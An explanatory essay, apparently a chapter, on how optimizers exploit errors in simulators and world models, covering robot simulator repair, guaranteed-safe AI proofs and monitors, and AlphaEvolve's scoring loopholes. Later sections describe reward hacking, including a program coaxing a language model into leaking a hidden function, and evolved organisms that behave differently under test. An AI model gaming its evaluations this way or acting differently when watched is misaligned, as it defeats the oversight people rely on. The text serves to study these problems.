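Lipson, Bongard and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Robotics for Legged Machines*, describe a simple way to repair a simulator. Evolution finds a controller in a rough simulator, and the robot tries it once. If the robot does something unexpected, the method evolves the simulator instead, scoring each candidate version by how well it reproduces what the robot actually did. The best version is used to evolve the next controller, and the cycle repeats until a controller works.

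In one experiment, the unknowns were the masses of nine body parts and the delays in eight sensors. Over 50 runs, the method estimated the delays well and the masses less well, because delays show up directly in the sensor readings, while mass affects them only through the robot's movement. Controllers from the partially repaired simulator still transferred smoothly to the target robot, whereas those from the original simulator failed completely. Lipson and colleagues note that the evolved simulators captured only what mattered for the task, which is also what Jakobi wanted from a minimal simulation.

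In similar experiments with damaged robots, four or five trials were usually enough to identify the damage and recover most of the lost performance. However, the "physical" robots were themselves simulated. Identifying the damage only required finding the right values for things the simulator could already represent, which is much easier than discovering a physical effect it lacks.

Testing the best controller can be less informative than testing a movement on which rival simulators disagree. Suppose three simulators all predict that one movement will carry the robot 20 cm. Whatever the robot does, the result cannot show which simulator is best. If they predict 5, 20 and 35 cm for another movement, one trial will probably rule out two of them.

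The method in Bongard and Lipson's *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests* (2005) evolves two populations, one of models and one of tests. It favors models that explain the data collected so far and tests for which those models make different predictions. It then runs the best test on the target system, adds the result to the data, and evolves the models again.

Their group later tried the method on a physical four-legged robot, which had to work out how its limbs were arranged from two tilt sensors. It made 16 movements in each attempt. When it chose movements based on how much its models disagreed, the final model had the right arrangement in 13 of 30 attempts, compared with 7 and 8 of 30 for two versions that moved at random. Those differences could be due to chance, but the models built from chosen movements were also clearly more accurate on average. After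 part of a leg broke off, the robot's estimate of that leg's length was off by an average of 2.2 cm with chosen movements, and 4.6 and 5.6 cm with random ones.

Disagreement among models is still an imperfect guide to where they need repair. Across the 30 attempts before the damage, its correlation with the models' actual error was only 0.43, and it cannot reveal an error that all the models share. The test the models disagree on most may also be too difficult for crude models to learn from, and the same laboratory later tried making the tests harder more gradually.

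Koos and colleagues object that such tests are not directed at the task, so the robot may use them to learn details of its body that are irrelevant to walking. They also point out that the method does not stop the final search from exploiting the remaining errors. To explain the difference between predicted and real gaits on the four-legged robot, they suggested slipping, friction and fast movements, none of which a model of the limbs' arrangement would capture.

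### Running the exploits on a humanoid

A learned world model is easier to repair in one respect, because new examples can change any of its predictions without a programmer having to supply the right equations. Amigo and colleagues used an optimizer to choose which examples to collect.

A G1 humanoid robot had to lift a box by its handle. A video model with 1.4 billion parameters learned to predict frames from 16.5 hours of unstructured play on the real robot. A second network judged from each predicted frame whether the robot was doing the task. The policy was trained from scratch entirely inside these models, without copying human demonstrations.

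At first the policy relied on the exploits already mentioned, in which the model predicted that the box would teleport into the robot's grasp or fly to its hand. Amigo and colleagues ran such policies on the real robot and recorded what happened. A real box does not come to a hand that hasn't touched it, so each recording gave the model a counterexample to a prediction that the policy had relied on.

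They then trained the video model further on the original play data and all the new recordings, gave it a fresh reward network, and let reinforcement learning search for exploits again. They did this seven times. Each round added between 0.19 and 1.00 hours of data, for a total of 4.4 hours, about a fifth of the final dataset. When they replayed the two exploits in the repaired model, the box no longer teleported or flew to the hand.

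The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 real trials. A policy that copied 231 human demonstrations lifted it in 7, so the experiment does not show that training in the world model was better than copying. A policy trained with PPO in the same world model succeeded only once. That failure may have had little to do with exploitation, because PPO also learned more slowly and earned less reward inside the model.

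Amigo and colleagues ran policies from the unrepaired model on the real robot to collect data, but they don't report how often those policies succeeded. They also don't report a comparison with adding 4.4 hours of ordinary play instead of recordings of exploits. Their before-and-after videos are good evidence that the repairs removed particular exploits, but we don't know how much the repairs contributed to the 8 successes.

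*WoVR* made a comparison closer to the missing one. Adding 1,000 attempts by the improved policy raised later success about four times as much as adding 1,000 by the starting policy. The attempts were not selected for exploiting the model, but the result supports collecting data in the situations the policy reaches after recent optimization.

In the humanoid study, a person wearing a headset also controlled the robot inside the learned model and looked for situations that the model predicted badly. The team then collected real data in those situations. This can uncover errors that make a good action look useless, which an optimizer is unlikely to find because it avoids actions that score badly.

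### Asking people which prediction looks real

Some repairs to the model may not require tests on the robot. *RENEW*, released by Bhamidipaty and colleagues in July 2026, trains a dynamics model by having people choose the more realistic of two imagined outcomes. It uses these choices because people can recognize an impossible movement even if they could not demonstrate the correct one.

For a single step, the model's probability that a person will prefer outcome A to outcome B is

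P(A preferred) = T̂(A) / (T̂(A) + T̂(B))

where T̂ is the probability that the model gives to each outcome. Suppose a maze model gives a probability of 0.6 to the robot passing through a wall and 0.3 to the wall stopping it. It then predicts that a person will choose the impossible outcome 67% of the time. If the person chooses the other one, training raises the probability that the wall stops the robot relative to the probability that it passes through.

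If people are asked which robot does better at the maze, they may well choose the one that goes through the wall, since it reaches the goal sooner, and training on that answer would reward the exploit. Asking which outcome is more realistic avoids this.

Comparisons carry much less information than real data. When training models from scratch, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million comparisons to match the accuracy they got from 1,000 recorded moves. Repairing a mostly correct model took far fewer. In small mazes, 1,600 comparisons made a large difference when the method concentrated on states where an ensemble's predictions differed.

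That way of choosing comparisons did not always beat choosing starting states evenly. In mazes of 20 by 20 squares, the repaired model predicted 94.9% of moves correctly, against 93.2% with evenly chosen states, but the margins of error overlap. On two simple control tasks with continuous motion, choosing evenly did better when each comparison involved only two candidates. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that disagreement is a noisier sign of error in continuous problems.

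A program made the comparisons in these tests. People would make mistakes, and they could judge only visible errors. They would notice a box teleporting, but hardly any of them could tell from a video that friction is 5% too low. The experiments also measured how accurately the model predicted moves, but not whether policies trained in it stopped exploiting it. The method therefore looks most promising for glaring errors like those in the humanoid study, though it still needs to be tried with human judges.

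### Why test what the optimizer prefers?

The choice of which controllers to test can matter a lot, as the earlier example of a bug that one controller in 10,000 triggers shows. If an engineer runs ten randomly chosen controllers on the real robot, the chance that they include one that triggers the bug is about 0.1%. But a search over 100,000 controllers is almost certain to include one, and its high score will make it the winner, so a single real test of the winner exposes the error.

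Simulated trials are easier to run than real ones, so it makes sense to use the optimizer to find possible simulator errors and the robot to confirm them. This also focuses the real-world tests on errors that affect the outcome. A simulator may be wrong about thousands of movements that no successful policy would make, and repairing those errors would waste time.

If a model underrates a good behavior, testing only the behaviors it currently rates highest may never reveal it. The real robot's best gait in the transferability experiment may have been one such behavior. Using some tests on unusual controllers, or on those for which rival models' predictions differ, makes such behavior more likely to be found.

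How a designer uses real-world tests should also depend on how many are available. The transferability approach reduced each test to a single disparity value and worked with about ten tests. The humanoid study recorded 4.4 hours of data, or roughly 160,000 frames at ten per second, and every frame could help correct the model. A designer with only a few short trials should probably use them to learn which behaviors to avoid. Correcting the model makes more sense when each trial yields a lot of data, or when the task requires behavior that the model currently gets wrong.

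### What real tests leave open

After one exploit is removed, another may become the best-scoring option. Suppose a model has five bugs, and exploiting any of them scores higher than exploiting none. If each round of testing finds and fixes only the bug whose exploit scores highest, the best-scoring behavior will still be an exploit after four rounds. A stronger search may then find rarer bugs that the earlier rounds missed. The humanoid study stopped after seven rounds, but Amigo and colleagues do not say whether the last search for exploits found any.

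Repairing a model can also worsen predictions that used to be right. In the puzzle game Sokoban, training on evenly chosen comparisons raised the average prediction error from 0.038 to 0.043, while choosing them by disagreement lowered it to 0.026. A policy that was safe to train in the original model may therefore not be safe to train in the repaired one.

A test that helped choose a policy gives a biased estimate of how good that policy is. Suppose ten policies each succeed 70% of the time, and an engineer tries each of them ten times and keeps the one with the most successes. On average, the winner will succeed in about nine of its ten trials, although it is no better than the others. This is the optimizer's curse again, caused by luck in real trials instead of errors in a simulator. *T-Resilience* ends by keeping the controller that went furthest on the robot, so an unbiased estimate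 of that controller's speed would require another trial.

Fresh trials avoid the bias, but establishing reliability takes many of them. Eight successes in ten trials give a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97% for the true success rate. To be 95% confident that a policy fails less than 1% of the time, an engineer would need 299 trials without a failure, and would have to start the count again if the policy or the robot's surroundings changed.

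Some exploits are too dangerous to test in the real world. When the humanoid reached for a box that did not come, it presumably just wasted a trial, but a policy that exploited an error in simulated collisions could break the robot or hurt someone. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving, dragging the person along. Nobody would stage that event to correct a model, so for such failures designers have to rely on people's judgment of predicted outcomes, limits on what the system can do, or a proof that the failure cannot happen.

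## Does proving safety against a world model escape the problem?

A proof of safety can cover every situation that a world model allows, including those too dangerous or too numerous to test. But it doesn't make the model accurate, so a policy can be provably safe in the model and still dangerous in reality. Proponents of such proofs have several ways to deal with this, which work best when designers can bound their uncertainty or when a system can notice a model error in time to react.

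### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals with three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification and produces a guarantee, ideally a proof that others can check.

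For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of rules about collisions and lawful driving. The world model would describe other vehicles, pedestrians, roads and weather, and the verifier would bound the probability that the car breaks a rule. Without a world model, the verifier could only prove things about the car's outputs, such as that it never turns the wheel past a certain angle. It couldn't bound the probability that a turn injures someone, because that depends on what is outside the car.

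An error in the specification can lead to something like reward hacking, and an error in the world model can lead to model exploitation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the first danger, noting that a measure of harm may work in normal situations but fail once a system optimizes against it.

They also rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A trained black-box simulator, such as the video models that robots have trained in, ranks just above having no world model. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of physics higher still.

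The main attraction of a proof is that it can cover more situations than testing can. Dalrymple (2024) explains in *Safeguarded AI* that any test examines a finite sample of situations, whereas a proof can cover an infinite family of starting conditions. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users got around its safeguards within a day. A proof can also be very hard to find but easy to check, so an untrusted AI system could search for the proof and a small, trusted program could check it.

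### From the model to the world

To turn a guarantee about the model into one about the world, a designer also needs a bound on the model's error. Suppose a verifier proves that a policy fails with probability at most p over H steps in the model, and that the model's worst one-step error is δ, as defined earlier. Picture the model and the real system running side by side from the same state. At each step, they can move to the same next state with a probability of at least 1 − δ, so they stay together for all H steps with a probability of at least 1 − Hδ. While they are together, the real system fails only if the model does. Therefore

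P(real failure) ≤ p + Hδ

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula in a footnote. If a policy always satisfies the specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the real system satisfies the specification for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, the bound works out as follows:

| Failure probability proved in the model | Worst one-step error δ | Bound on real failure |
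|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.00001 | 1% |
| Zero | 0.00001 | 1% |
| One in a million | 0.0000001 | 0.01% |
| One in a million | 0.000000001 | 0.0002% |

When δ is 0.00001, proving that failure is impossible in the model is hardly better than proving that its probability is one in a million, because almost all of the bound comes from the model's error. Lowering the bound on the real risk to two in a million requires a δ of one in a billion. To establish that δ with 95% confidence, an engineer would need to test a single action in a single state about three billion times.

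The bound is pessimistic because it counts every departure from the model as a failure, and most departures are probably harmless. But optimization can make the harmful ones more likely. Suppose a warehouse robot earns more the faster it drives, and has to be able to stop within 2 m in case something blocks its way. Its stopping distance is

d = v²/(2μg)

where v is its speed, μ measures the floor's grip and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the model puts μ at 0.6, the fastest speed that passes the proof is 4.85 m/s, and an optimizer will choose it. If μ is really 0.5, the robot needs 2.4 m and hits the obstacle. A human operator who drove at 3 m/s would have stopped in less than a meter on the same floor, so recordings of human driving would not reveal that this error mattered.

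The error bound therefore has to hold in every state the optimizer can bring the system to, not just those that earlier systems have reached. This is especially important if the designer trains a policy to pass the proof. Dalrymple's plan included a training loop similar to reinforcement learning, which could use cases where the policy violates the specification as new training examples. Suppose one candidate policy in a million is capable and truly safe, while one in 10,000 is capable and looks safe only because of an error in the model. Both kinds are safe in the model, so the verifier correctly passes them, but about 99% of the policies that pass are unsafe in reality.

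A safety specification has one advantage over an ordinary reward. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy it completely, which is meant to relieve the pressure to optimize. Once the warehouse robot can stop in 2 m, it gains nothing by looking even safer in the model. But it still gains by driving faster, which pushes it to the edge of what the specification permits.

Designers could also train the policy in one model and verify it in another, so that training doesn't select for policies that exploit errors in the verifier's model. This protection would weaken if they kept training until a policy passed, because they would then be selecting for policies that exploit those errors.

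### Allowing for more than reality contains

Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a world model so that it can return a set of probability distributions for what happens next, rather than a single prediction. The verifier has to show that the system is safe under all of them. If the set includes everything that might happen in the real world, the model overapproximates reality. The proof then applies to the real world without adding Hδ, though the model may be very imprecise.

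In the warehouse, the designer might let μ range from 0.4 to 0.7. The robot's top speed then falls by 18%, to 3.96 m/s, but the proof now holds for the real floor, where the robot stops in 1.6 m. Randomizing μ over the same range would give weaker protection, because training would optimize only the average score.

This is the proponents' best reply, because nobody can predict the world exactly, and setting limits on it is easier. The limits still have to be right. If someone spills oil and μ drops to 0.2, for example, the robot needs 4 m to stop. As with randomization, wider ranges may not help with something the model leaves out, such as a shelf that can fall on the robot.

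Wide limits can also make a system useless. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviors, since an accurate model of human behavior would amount to a general AI system. If the set includes a person stepping directly in front of the warehouse robot at any moment, no speed above zero is provably safe. The designer has to exclude some behavior, perhaps by assuming nobody moves faster than 2 m/s, and then the proof doesn't cover a person who runs.

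Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Stating the assumptions is worthwhile, but they may still be false. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then accurate enough models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because such a system needs accurate predictions only for the plan it chooses. A proof needs accurate predictions, or at least valid bounds, for everything the system might do, in a form that a verifier can use and people can audit.

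### Betting on the cautious theory

Designers who don't know which model is right can keep many and weigh them by the evidence. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use such a collection to derive bounds on the risk of harm in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They compare it to a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, one of them correct. A majority vote could overrule the member who is right, so the committee would be safer if it listened to the most worried member whose theory was still plausible.

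In Bayesian statistics, each theory starts with a prior probability. Observations raise the probability of theories that predicted them well and lower that of the others. The updated probability is called the posterior. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability and keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. They estimate the risk as the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts.

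For example, suppose three theories judge one action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 26% | 2% |
| C | 4% | 30% |

The weighted average is about 1.8%. With α = 0.05, the rule drops theory C and estimates the risk at 2%. With α = 0.01, it keeps theory C and estimates the risk at 30%.

The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 1 − η, the true risk never exceeds this estimate, at any time and for any action. It requires

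α < η × (prior probability of the true theory)

so α has to be very small if the true theory seemed unlikely at the start. Unlike a simple average, the bound allows for the possibility that the truth is a minority view. It also holds when the data come from an agent whose behavior keeps changing, as they do during optimization.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a small artificial problem. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and an "explosion" ended the episode if a reward was too high. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated risk was above a threshold. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were common. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the weighted average.

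This problem had 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee would require an α below 0.00005, a very cautious setting. For larger values of α, the estimate still exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. It usually underestimated the risk of an action that was 50% likely to cause an explosion. This matters because the high rewards that attracted the agent also set off the explosions.

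The test was favorable because the true theory was always among the 1,024. If every theory leaves out the same effect, the true theory has a prior probability of zero and the guarantee no longer holds. More data would then raise the probability of the theories that best match the observations as a whole, and these could all be wrong about a rare accident.

Real systems would also have to estimate the posterior, probably with a neural network. An agent might learn to find loopholes in this estimate, just as an optimizer can find them in an uncertainty penalty. Bengio and colleagues list ensuring that this has not happened as an open problem.

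### Checking the model while the system runs

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from the premise that any model of a physical system deviates from the real world. A proof about the model covers the real system only as long as the system fits the model. The ModelPlex method checks that fit during operation, so that a system can switch to a safe fallback when its behavior departs from what the model allows. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the proofs to the program that runs on a robot. The match between the physical environment and the model remains unproved, and verified monitors check it while the robot runs.

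The fallback needs its own guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. In one design Dalrymple describes, the verifier must confirm before each action that a simple backup controller would very likely be able to bring the system to a safe state after it. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over at once, because the previous check has already shown that it can very likely recover from the current state.

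Monitoring can improve the earlier bound. Suppose the backup handles all but a fraction m of departures from the model. The real failure probability is then at most

p + mHδ

With m at 1%, the example of one in a million over 1,000 steps improves from a bound of about 1% to about 0.01%.

A monitor would be very effective against some of the exploits in learned models. When the humanoid held out its hand and the real box didn't fly to it, the prediction was wrong immediately and nothing had broken. The slippery warehouse is harder because the floor's lack of grip shows up only when the robot brakes, and by then the robot may be too close to stop. The backup can't help if it relies on the same brakes and the same assumption about the floor. Testing the brakes farther back would have revealed the problem in time, provided the floor was equally slippery there.

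Rare events are also hard to monitor. If the model gives an accident a probability of one in a million per trip and the real figure is one in a hundred, most trips will still look normal, so the error may go unnoticed until an accident happens.

An optimizer may also favor behavior that is hard to monitor effectively. A policy that scores higher by driving fast leaves less time between a warning and a crash, which raises m. The check on the backup controller limits this, but only to the extent that the model of the backup is accurate.

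Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. This makes each proof easier, but 100 periods of ten steps have the same total Hδ as one period of 1,000 steps unless people use what they observe to correct the model between periods.

### How much of the world can a proof cover?

Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that no one will soon have strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and according to Dickson the most important threats are too complicated to represent accurately in symbols.

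Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs in its design. The proof did not cover the landing itself or the possibility of a faulty transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect proofs about the software would leave about 80% of the risk.

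Biology is much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose verifying that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data about the particular body. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly concede in a footnote that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans.

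Dickson raises another problem that a better model would not solve. The machine a buyer receives may differ from the one described in the proof, because it has a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Someone would have to keep inspecting the hardware to check that the proof still applied.

A reader of the post replied that Dickson was criticizing a more ambitious proposal than the one proponents had made. To prevent misuse of a DNA synthesizer, for example, it may be enough to prove that the machine cannot make certain known pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human body. Dickson also says proponents mostly seek failure rates of zero, although Dalrymple and colleagues accept bounds on the probability of failure. Both corrections are fair, but the narrower proof would not rule out harmful sequences missing from the list of known pathogens.

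Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable, much as programmers can write programs that are easy to check. This would help with a lock or a processor, where the designer controls how it works, but it helps less with harm to things outside the designer's control. Another commenter gave the example of a program whose harmless-looking requests set off an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every other system the program might affect.

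The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one approach among several but thinks many papers claim too much for it. Dickson also expects formal verification to keep making cars and drones safer. The case for proofs is strongest for components with a clear purpose and a limited set of interactions, and weakest for an AI system that acts in the world at large.

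### Where verified software failed

Software is an easier case than the physical world because people built nearly everything a program interacts with. Even so, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems that came with machine-checked proofs.

The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, keep copies of data on several computers, and the copies have to stay consistent even if messages go missing or a computer crashes. The proofs covered the protocols the computers follow. A thin layer of unverified code, the shim layer, connected the verified parts to the network and the disk. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, compared the systems and ran tests. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols in particular.

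| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Chapar assumed a reliable network but used one that can lose or duplicate messages |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault could make a tool approve incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect only once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the shim layer made servers crash or hang, and Verdi could lose data if a server crashed while saving a copy of its state. In another case, a function from verified code failed because it used up a limited area of memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover how much memory the function needed.

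Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that, as they understood the property they were proving, it did not require filtering out duplicates. A user could easily have understood the property differently.

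The study also supports verification. Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the verified protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right, while mature systems without proofs had many. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its shim layer. The proofs seem to have prevented errors in the parts they covered, and the failures seem to have come from the assumptions around them. Three research prototypes are too few to show how common such failures are in general.

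These bugs mostly show where to look for errors in a world model. The faulty interfaces were typically only a few hundred lines long, and they contained the developers' assumptions about how the network, disk and operating system behave. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these interfaces that, among other things, reordered and duplicated messages and produced artificial disk errors. The tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The designers of a verified robot could likewise aim their real-world tests at the assumptions behind the proof. But they wouldn't have a documented list of what can go wrong on a warehouse floor, as there is for a network.

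Nobody had optimized these systems to exploit the faulty assumptions. A policy trained to earn high rewards while passing verification might well find errors that ordinary use would not.

### A change of course at ARIA

The most prominent attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. In the programme's first thesis, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI system operate only after a proof that its risk was acceptable. AI would help build the world models, but teams of people would audit them, because the guarantee would depend on those models. The programme planned to develop software tools, train AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the results in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials.

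In November 2025, ARIA dropped the second of these parts. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the decision to the pace of AI progress. Dalrymple had come to expect that general AI systems would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway, so a dedicated team to develop them seemed much less valuable. The programme instead put more effort into the tools and widened their scope to include software and hardware verification.

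ARIA then changed the demonstrations, cancelling a planned funding call for physical applications and making cybersecurity the main focus. It let existing projects finish. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, again attributes the change to AI advancing faster than expected. In particular, this progress had disproved the hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. ARIA also considered the need for reliable tools most urgent in cybersecurity.

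In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It moved £18 million from training AI systems to building tools. None of these reasons concerns the accuracy of world models.

Proofs have a better record in software than in the physical world. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. The testers were in effect optimizers searching for a false assumption, and their failure to find one is much stronger evidence than a proof alone, at least for the kinds of attack they tried.

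Safety proofs still depend on the world model, even when they can be found faster. Ammann writes that as verification scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is also building tools to help people examine them. The second thesis still includes runtime monitoring as an extra layer of defense. It also sets out later work on physical systems, in which a verifier would certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup together. In the meantime, the programme's 2026 funding call had two tracks, building verified security-critical components and adversarial evaluation.

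## How far does the precedent reach beyond evolved robots?

Optimizers have also exploited faulty models in chemistry and mathematics, so the problem is not limited to robots. The comparison is less certain for AI systems that can reason about whether they are in a simulation. Such a system could find a model's errors faster than evolution did, but it could also recognize them as errors and avoid relying on them. Models of people may be easier to exploit than models of robots, because people change their behavior in response to a policy.

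### Atoms at a single point

William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. An arrangement's fitness depended on the energy predicted by the physicists' well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms. Evolution put every atom at the same point in space, an arrangement for which the model predicted very low energy. Lehman and colleagues report that the physicists patched the model to prevent this and tried again. The new run also produced very low energies, this time by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

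Lehman and colleagues don't give the energy formula, but at least one standard formula has a fault that would produce the first result. The Buckingham potential gives the energy of two atoms at distance r as

E(r) = A e^(−Br) − C/r⁶

where the first term is repulsion, the second is attraction, and A, B and C are constants. It works well at ordinary distances. As r approaches zero, though, the repulsion levels off at A while the attraction grows without limit, so the predicted energy falls toward minus infinity. A physicist who checked the formula only on realistic arrangements would never see this, but an optimizer looking for the lowest energy would prefer it to any real molecule.

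This case involved only a search and a model that was accurate for the arrangements people had thought to check, with no controller, moving parts or simulated collisions. Other absurd results in the same collection have a different cause. An evolved lens system outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick. The optical calculations may well have been right, in which case the fault was in the specification, which set no limit on thickness.

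### Loopholes in mathematics

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, evolves computer programs. A large language model rewrites some of the better programs, in place of random mutation, and the user's scoring program then runs and scores each new version. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), most of which involve finding an object with some extreme property. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36.

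Georgiev and colleagues also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the scoring instead of genuine solutions. In their first problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a function that maximizes a certain ratio of integrals. The scoring program estimated the integrals numerically. Such estimates usually rely on a function's values at a limited number of points, so they can be badly wrong for a function with narrow spikes. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always eventually produced a highly irregular one with an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths, as they did for several related problems. The area under a step function is a sum of rectangles, so a program can calculate it without this kind of error.

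Another problem was to find how few triangles a large network can contain, given the share of its pairs of nodes that are joined. The answer is a curve, which AlphaEvolve had to trace by finding 100 example networks, each giving a point on or above it. The scoring program joined these points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath.

AlphaEvolve soon reached a smaller area than the correct one. The true curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass underneath. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. For example, a network with half of its pairs of nodes joined may contain no triangles. With two-thirds joined, at least 22.2% of all sets of three nodes must form triangles. Halfway between, the straight line gives 11.1%, but the true minimum is 11.9%.

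Georgiev and colleagues fixed this by using the facts that the curve never falls as the share of joined pairs rises and that its slope is never more than 3. From each point, the new scoring program drew a flat line to the left and a line with a slope of 3 to the right. The true curve can't rise above any of these lines, so the area under all of them is never smaller than the true area. In the example, the two known points would give a value of 22.2% at the halfway mark. That is much too high, but AlphaEvolve could lower it only by finding better networks. With the new scoring program, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

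They were similarly cautious with a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can get around the corners of a corridor. They counted only the small cells of the object that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole way. This cautious count guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, less than 2% below the estimate of 1.84.

Exact scoring removes model exploitation completely, because the score is then the thing the mathematician cares about and J_T̂ equals J_T. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* points out that a computer can confirm a proof without human involvement, which makes exact scoring feasible in much of mathematics. It isn't feasible for robots, because no program can calculate exactly how a real floor will affect a real wheel. Conservative scoring, such as the uncertainty penalties and ranges of friction values in earlier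 sections, carries over to robots better, but it needs a valid bound on the error. A theorem provided that bound for the network problem, but for a warehouse floor somebody has to measure the grip and assume it won't change.

Exact arithmetic also can't fix an imprecisely defined rule. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve evolved programs to guess a hidden mathematical function. The programs could ask simple questions of a cheap language model that had been given the function and told never to reveal it. The best programs asked questions that got the model to write out the function in its answer. They did identify the function, so this was reward hacking. Georgiev and colleagues then restricted the answers to yes or no, which stopped the leak, although the model often answered wrongly.

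A suspiciously good score can also be genuine. On a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what Georgiev and colleagues believed to be the complete answer. When they looked at its polynomials, they found they had overlooked a consequence of one of the problem's conditions. They proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

The AlphaEvolve cases are some of the best evidence that exploitation was not just a product of crude early tools. The search used a modern language model and expert mathematicians supplied the scoring programs, yet loopholes still appeared. Georgiev and colleagues don't count how often this happened, but they set out to report every problem they tried, including the failures, so their account is less selective than a collection of hand-picked anecdotes.

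### Passing a test without understanding it

Sims's evolved swimming creatures had no representation of the simulator or of the real water it was supposed to imitate. A capable AI system might represent both and behave one way in tests and another way afterward. But an experiment by Charles Ofria, which Lehman and colleagues describe, shows that selection can produce such behavior without any understanding.

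Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and occasionally mutate. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and therefore multiplied faster. He wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, and improvements in copying speed would have confused the results. So he paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

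Copying rates held steady at first and then started to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them, so the test did not detect how quickly they multiplied everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because the organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. If ten such mutants arise, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.1%, and a single survivor can start a faster-growing line.

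The organisms' first trick was a form of model exploitation because it depended on a difference between the test and the normal environment. Their second trick would have worked even in a perfect copy of the normal environment, because it relied on the test being brief. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing in real time any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

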